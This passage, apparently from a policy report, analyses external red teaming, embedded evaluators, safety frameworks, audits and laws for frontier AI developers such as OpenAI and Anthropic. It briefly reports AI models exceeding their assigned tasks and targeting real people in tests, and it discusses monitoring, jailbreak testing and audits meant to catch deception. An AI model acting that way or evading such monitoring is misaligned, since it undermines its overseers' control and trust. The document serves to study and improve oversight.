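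The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it also relies on a company to confirm facts that embarrass it. The right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, though if it refuses, readers may learn only that something is missing.

Transluce has given the most detail about its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can request more access as it goes, that OpenAI decides on each request, and that the final report will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

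The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the weakest part of this agreement. The main argument for placing evaluators inside companies was that models can be dangerous before release, yet the public will hear nothing from Transluce about a model that OpenAI keeps for its own use. The committee will still hear from Transluce, so the arrangement may improve OpenAI's decisions, but outsiders won't be able to check them.

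### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of what placing outside evaluators inside a company can produce. The question matters for outside testing because faster progress leaves less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, because progress on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results may not carry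 over to other work.

The main public evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of this index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

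METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Inside access improved this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation hard to maintain, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

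METR still had much less freedom than an employee. Anthropic could decline requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division. According to Brinsa, the evaluators relied on documents and conversations with staff, and never asked to use the unreleased models.

The study is also relevant to Gyges's worry about social ties. While it was under way, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. That was probably the best available response, but longer placements will make such offers more common, because the company can see how good the evaluators are.

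### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

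Anthropic made the redactions because of competitors rather than attackers, saying they removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details had commercial value and might speed up rivals' research.

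In this case, the details that would help a competitor are also the ones readers need to judge the conclusion. This makes the secrecy different from hiding the steps of a jailbreak, where the public can usually judge the result without the dangerous details. Anthropic's argument has some merit even for people who don't care about its profits, since helping other companies move faster could make AI development more dangerous. But the argument also suits Anthropic, and METR recorded it without endorsing it.

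Readers can still check quite a lot, because METR published its analysis of the index, how the result changes under different assumptions, and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also listed reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate. Readers can conclude from this that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but they have to rely on METR for anything more precise. They can't confirm that progress has doubled, because the alternative analyses range from almost no change to nearly triple the old rate.

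One improvement would be for Anthropic to let some redactions expire after a year, because details of how a company trains its models lose much of their commercial value once rivals have caught up. Anthropic could also show the full report to a second independent body and let that body state whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report.

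### The dispute over Altman's pledge

OpenAI's November programme drew criticism because Altman had promised much more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his September promise of "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

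Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily started the programme with credible partners, but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

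OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

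The critics are right that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee, and in its reply OpenAI explains why a first programme might be modest but not why Altman promised more. Their case against the programme itself is weaker, because a team with six weeks can examine a set of alignment tests properly but would learn little from trying to examine the whole company. OpenAI also plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

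OpenAI also has a legitimate security concern. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but every outside organisation with an employee's access gives attackers another way into the company. This is a good reason to keep sensitive records on the company's own devices, but a less convincing reason to limit whom evaluators may talk to.

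### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before OpenAI announced its programme, a dispute began over what its employees could tell outside evaluators. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

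Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its audit. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and committed a "significant breach of trust". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not made the specific reasons public.

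In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the researchers denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to the press about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had fired her over an accusation that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

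Without documents from either side, outsiders can't tell whose account is accurate. The accounts may be partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company had not approved. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or greatly restricting outside auditors. OpenAI didn't end that work, and less than six weeks later it announced two new assessments by METR. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have offered broader access without the dispute.

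Whoever was right, the dismissals give OpenAI's employees a reason to tell evaluators less. Clear written rules would help. Apollo's list of approved staff, which critics see as a restriction, also protects the people on it, because they can show that the company permitted the conversation. An employee who has noticed a problem but isn't on the list is in a much worse position, since Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. The open letter's conditions don't solve this, because they protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who speak to them.

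## How outside testing fits into company safety frameworks

Companies need rules for what to do with outside evaluators' findings, and safety frameworks are supposed to provide them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### From threshold to decision

A framework begins with threat models, which are plausible ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's rules for biology show how it gets from there to a decision:

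1. The company sets a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
2. The company tests whether the model has reached the threshold, and tries to draw out its full ability.
3. If the model has reached it, the company must put certain safeguards in place. OpenAI requires them before release for High and already during development for Critical.
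4. Named people decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a company can't call its model harmless just because competitors' models are equally dangerous. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic instead used other current models as the baseline, arguing that they could produce the same attack demonstration. That comparison is fair for judging how much harm one flaw adds, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model needs safeguards.

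METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Why a company needs both

A framework can require a safeguard, but somebody still has to check that it works and is switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Outside testers who attacked only the public product would have missed this too, so a company should let them test every route by which people reach the model.

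Red teaming can also find risks that a company's framework doesn't list. OpenAI's framework tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices fits none of them, and a company that tested only for its listed risks might have launched the model without noticing the problem.

A safety framework can settle in advance what a company will do if red teaming shows that a safeguard fails. Red teaming can't supply that rule itself. AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent or its predecessor, but that number alone doesn't determine whether to launch. Without a rule for acting on the results, even a thorough test may change nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticizes xAI on this point, finding no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

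Outside tests also have to match the company's thresholds. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 explicitly did not cover whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds, so Anthropic had to work out for itself how the findings applied to them. Anyone who commissions a test to inform a threshold decision should give the testers the exact wording of the threshold and ask them whether the model crosses it.

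### The three frameworks compared

The table compares the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2025. Anthropic's policy works largely through Risk Reports, in which the company periodically assesses the risks from its models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of these reports but had not requested one for the August report.

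| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside testing required? | The Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report | Optional. OpenAI says it will "engage with" experts "across and beyond OpenAI" | The Future of Life Institute still asks it to establish an independent audit |
| At what stage? | METR's reviews of the August report came after the models were in use. Tests before a launch rest on separate agreements | It varies. OpenAI promised outside tests of Astra during development | Its internal review of safeguards comes before release |
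| Who sees the results? | Outside reviewers may see a private report, and the public sees a redacted one | The Safety Advisory Group and leadership, while a board committee "provides oversight" | An internal governance body |
| Does a bad result bind the company? | Version 3 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | "We do not deploy" High models until risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI judges when that is | It has conditions for halting, but it is unclear who could enforce them against the executives |

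OpenAI's wording is the firmest of the three, since "we do not deploy" rules out launching first and adding safeguards later. But the promise depends on what "sufficiently minimized" means, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its own advisory group's view on that. Anthropic has submitted its risk assessments to more outside criticism than its rules seem to require. But this openness is voluntary, so the company can end it when a review becomes inconvenient.

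None of the three frameworks requires the company to act on an outside tester's finding. A finding can affect a release decision only if it persuades the people who apply the threshold, or embarrasses them once it is public.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still under development. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed below that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

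At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so keeping Astra inside the company would not have met this requirement. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

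OpenAI also promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model's capabilities, and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work. The second promise was sensible because AISI had discovered weeks earlier that models in its tests had targeted real people.

These measures used a lot of computing power and interrupted work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it was false. On 18 August, many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

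The framework accounts for only part of the slowdown. OpenAI suspended work on Astra and added monitoring in direct response to the threshold finding, but it attributed its two-week pause in some training to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The suspension and the monitoring are therefore better evidence of the framework's influence than the pause.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of developing exploits from known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

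In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it did not refuse them all, the case for release also depended on filters, monitoring, and limits on who could use its strongest abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

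The framework worked well as a warning system. OpenAI acted on a suspicion 25 days before announcing that it was correct. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake because capability tests tend to underestimate a model. But a rule about safeguards during development takes effect only after a test gives cause for concern. Astra had presumably gained these abilities some time before evaluations revealed them, which is a good reason to test checkpoints often during training.

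The framework was less convincing as a test of whether Astra was ready for release. It set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI was judging its own work. OpenAI's September announcement mentions external red teaming of the safeguards but reports no outside results. The public learned at the launch that AISI had still seen the model exceed its assigned task, but the framework's wording did not make the release depend on AISI's view.

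### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's threshold judgements more closely. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

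METR published two reviews of the report. The first, from 20 October, covered misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence presented, but not whether Anthropic had left something out. METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

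The second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research. METR had much deeper access for this review, with the private version of the report and extensive internal data from its study of Anthropic's research speed. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

These two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in Anthropic's July policy. It has two conditions:

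- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

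The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, and METR's estimate for October was also about two, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic could therefore defend its verdict, but the public wording made a close result look clearly negative. METR could point this out only because it had seen the private version.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The three positions differ, but all of them put the company close to it.

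METR had already found fault with an earlier report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that in February Anthropic based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too good for most of the tests it would otherwise have used. After its critical review in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The reviews have therefore had some influence on how Anthropic argues its case.

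The outside reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they covered. The review of automated research appeared 16 weeks after the report's cut-off date, and in the meantime Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR assessed both models before their release, but only briefly. A company that wants outside criticism to influence a threshold judgement should ask for it before the judgement becomes final, even if the first review has to be short.

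### Should the rules be stricter?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Seven outside experts graded nine companies and gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for their frameworks. The institute campaigns on AI risk and counts engagement with its own survey among its 37 indicators, so companies may see it more as a critic than as a neutral judge. However, the framework grades cover matters that any reader of the policies can check, such as who makes the decisions.

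The institute's main complaint is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approach a dangerous level. Some have made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's August report also lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report.

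The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitments and adopt quantitative thresholds. It asks OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. It wants Google DeepMind to make clear who can halt a deployment. The evidence for the index ends on 3 June, so it covers neither Anthropic's July policy nor OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra. That decision partly answers the criticism, because a company did hold back its own model, but OpenAI's leaders still made the final decision on when to resume.

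Companies reply that rigid rules don't suit the field while the science is changing so quickly. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework as offering "important flexibility across different models and contexts". Dario Amodei argued similarly in an October exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments and for writing a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier, where a company that stopped alone might not remain.

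Flexibility in measurement is reasonable. Anthropic already defines its threshold for automated research with a number, but that didn't settle whether the company had crossed it. Requiring numbers more strictly could also lead companies to choose what is easy to measure over what matters.

This argument is weaker as a reason for flexibility about who judges the result and what follows from it. Anthropic could keep its approximate measure of research speed and still commit to treating the threshold as crossed whenever an outside reviewer with full access finds it plausible that it has been. OpenAI could keep the words "sufficiently minimize" but let outside testers as well as its own leaders judge whether the safeguards meet that standard. Neither change would require better science. Amodei's point about competition is harder to answer, because a company that binds itself this way may fall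 behind one that doesn't.

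## How red teaming compares with audits and what the law requires

Developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to their safety frameworks. Listed companies prepare their own accounts, but an outside auditor must check them against accounting rules and sign a conclusion for investors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI safety. Some of its co-authors have an interest in the proposal. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for such audits, and several others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to carry out some of them.

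### How an audit proceeds

An audit starts from a standard, which in this proposal can come from the law, from industry practice or from the company's own promises. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on which risks and systems the audit covers and what would count as sufficient evidence, preferably before anyone has seen results.
2. The auditor gathers evidence across the organisation. Besides running tests, it reads logs, decision records and incident reports, interviews staff, and collects signed statements from managers.
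3. The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. The auditor records any objections, and an arbitrator settles disputes that remain.
4. The auditor issues a report with its conclusion, its reasoning and its level of assurance, which tells readers how much confidence the evidence supports.
5. The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary, along with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair.

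If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold that against it in the conclusion.

A red team does not need a standard or the company's records, and finding no failures does not certify anything. Brundage and colleagues would still include red teaming in any audit of misuse or security, because an auditor who only followed a checklist could approve filters that an expert would bypass in ten minutes.

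Auditors look at the whole organisation because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the best-known product and miss a riskier internal model. The company might loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, and a public product's safeguards offer little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights. A red team that sees only the finished product could miss any of these problems.

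In established professions, a careless auditor risks lawsuits, fines or the loss of a licence. AI auditing has no comparable system yet. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of listed US companies. They also worry about too much liability. Auditors are far smaller than the developers they would check, so the threat of one large lawsuit might lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. They propose protecting auditors who follow good practice, as long as the auditor or the developer remains liable for any harm. That is sensible, but it can't work until someone has defined good practice.

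### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper two levels are based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
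| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on tests, logs and interviews, and repeats some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas it didn't sample, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and records | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
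| AAL-4, very high | Checks continuously for deception, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a US–China treaty, in which each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

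AAL-1 is little more than a new name for existing practice. Fortune (2026) says it resembles the external evaluations AI companies already use, and the paper counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. The paper also concedes that some other professions wouldn't call such limited work an audit.

METR's autumn study at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 in length and access. But METR estimated the speed of research rather than checking the company against a standard, so the study was not an audit in the usual sense either.

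### Cost, missing standards and false comfort

Cost is unlikely to stop the largest developers from commissioning audits. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its Accenture partnership, which would pay for 200 audits a year at the lowest AAL-2 price. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford, and a company that pays for thorough audits is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A lead auditor needs a team that understands model testing, security and company governance, and should own no shares in the developer, which rules out many experienced people.

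Audits also can't replace a company's internal safety processes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, stresses that third-party assessments only complement them.

The lack of standards is a bigger problem than cost. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no widely accepted audit criteria with enough detail. Without such criteria, an auditor may simply confirm that a company followed its own rules, however weak. If a developer promises only to "consider" biological risks before each launch, an auditor can truthfully report that it kept its promise.

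The start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025. AI companies and more than 250 executives of large US firms contributed to it, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The framework is a start, but the public needs standards that go beyond what buyers and sellers find convenient. Companies may also aim to satisfy detailed criteria without reducing the risk.

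Even a competent audit can give false reassurance. People tend to think that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference accountants call the expectations gap. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues admit that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and their two lower levels largely assume that the company is honest.

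Relying on companies to check themselves has had worse results in at least one case. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its certification work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit is therefore worth having if its limits appear next to its conclusion. A good red-team report would be more useful than an audit if the public hears only that the company "passed".

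### One claim, checked three ways

Suppose a developer claims: "Our filters block biological misuse."

A red team of three jailbreak specialists and a biologist might spend 120 hours trying to get past the finished product's filters. If they obtain detailed and correct answers to harmful requests, the claim is false and the company knows what to repair. If they fail, jailbreaks could still succeed as often as once every 40 hours, by the rule of three. Either way, they learn nothing about versions of the model that the company didn't give them.

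A framework reviewer would judge whether the claim is good enough by checking what the company's framework requires of a model this capable, whether the evidence meets that requirement, and whether the right people approved it. The review might reveal that nobody had defined "block", or that the company had changed its filters since testing them. A reviewer who works only from the company's report, as METR did in October, would miss anything the company left out.

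An auditor would first make the claim specific enough to check, such as "From January to June, the filters ran on every route to the model and stopped at least 95% of an agreed set of harmful requests." The auditor would then list the routes, including those for business customers, contractors and staff, and compare the list with billing and computing records. They would also collect logs from each route, repeat some of the company's tests, bring in a red team, and interview the people who can switch the filters off.

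This might have revealed much sooner that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors. The chance of finding such a gap depends heavily on how the auditor samples the logs. Suppose that one of a company's 30 routes has no filters and carries 0.3% of all exchanges. If the auditor draws 300 exchanges at random from the whole company, the chance of including at least one unfiltered exchange is 1 − 0.997^300, or about 59%. If it instead draws ten from each route, it is certain to find the problem, provided that the company has disclosed the unfiltered route, which an auditor at AAL-2 can't be sure of.

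A company that wants to make this claim should start with the framework review, because the review establishes what the filters have to achieve. The red team can then test how strong the filters are, and the auditor can check that they were running everywhere.

| | Red teaming | Framework review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can we make the model or its safeguards fail? | Has the model reached a threshold, and are its safeguards good enough? | Are the company's claims true, and does it meet the standard? |
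| Evidence | Attacks and tests | Test results and the company's written argument | Records, logs, interviews and tests from across the company |
| Independence | Outsiders, whom the developer usually chooses | Mostly the company's own leaders, sometimes with outside reviewers | Outsiders with no stake in the company, under professional rules that AI auditing still lacks |
| Timing | Usually the last weeks before release | Before release, though METR's reviews of Anthropic's report came afterwards | At regular intervals and after major changes |
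| Output | A list of failures and the effort each took | A judgement about whether to proceed | A signed conclusion with a level of assurance |
| Power over release | None, unless the company acts on the findings | Strong if the leaders follow the framework, but they apply it themselves | None, unless a law, customer or insurer requires a clean audit |

### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 doesn't say who must do the testing, so a company's own red team could satisfy the requirement.

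The Code of Practice goes further. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, requires qualified independent evaluators to test for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

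A company can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it must not introduce a materially different danger. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor shouldn't qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version might.

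This exception might allow a company to release several models in a row without any external evaluation, each slightly stronger than the one before, even if the last was much more capable than the first. A model exempt from external testing can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, as long as it has completed the rest of the process.

The second exception applies when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that starts looking two weeks before launch shouldn't be able to use it. A company that does use the exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A shortage of evaluators could make this exception common.

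The Code also protects evaluators who test a model after its release. The company must not retaliate against them if they act responsibly, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts for work on unreleased models set no such limit.

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set itself. Outside evaluators cannot veto the release, but the company must tell the EU's AI Office how it reached its decision and whether their input influenced it.

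From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would take a released model off the market, but the model might already have caused damage.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

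New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model or to undergo an outside audit.

These laws would give an auditor little to check against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what the policies must achieve. They also find that the two state laws cover misuse and unintended behaviour only partly, while the EU Code covers both fully.

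A developer that operates in both the EU and California could still write a single framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, and includes a section on independent external assessors. A company that adopted it would commit to more outside scrutiny than SB 53 requires, and would then be legally bound under SB 53 to keep that commitment.

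### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord signed by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Deutscher lists its four recommendations:

- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and alignment, and can block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
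- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports and oversee repairs.

The accord has no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. It also had no dates until December.

On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

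Each company writes the standards its auditor will apply but, oddly, may hire the auditor a month before it has those standards. An auditor who starts on 31 December and reports to the board by the end of January will have time for at most an AAL-1 assessment.

It is also unclear what will count as an audit. OpenAI presented its November agreements with embedded evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, but those projects are research assessments that don't end in a formal verdict against a standard. Anyone who reads in January that a company now has an external auditor will still need to know what the auditor is checking, against which standard and at what level of assurance.

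The accord gives the government no power to stop a release. The board committees could have real influence because a board can overrule its executives, but the accord doesn't require them to delay a launch after bad audit results.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

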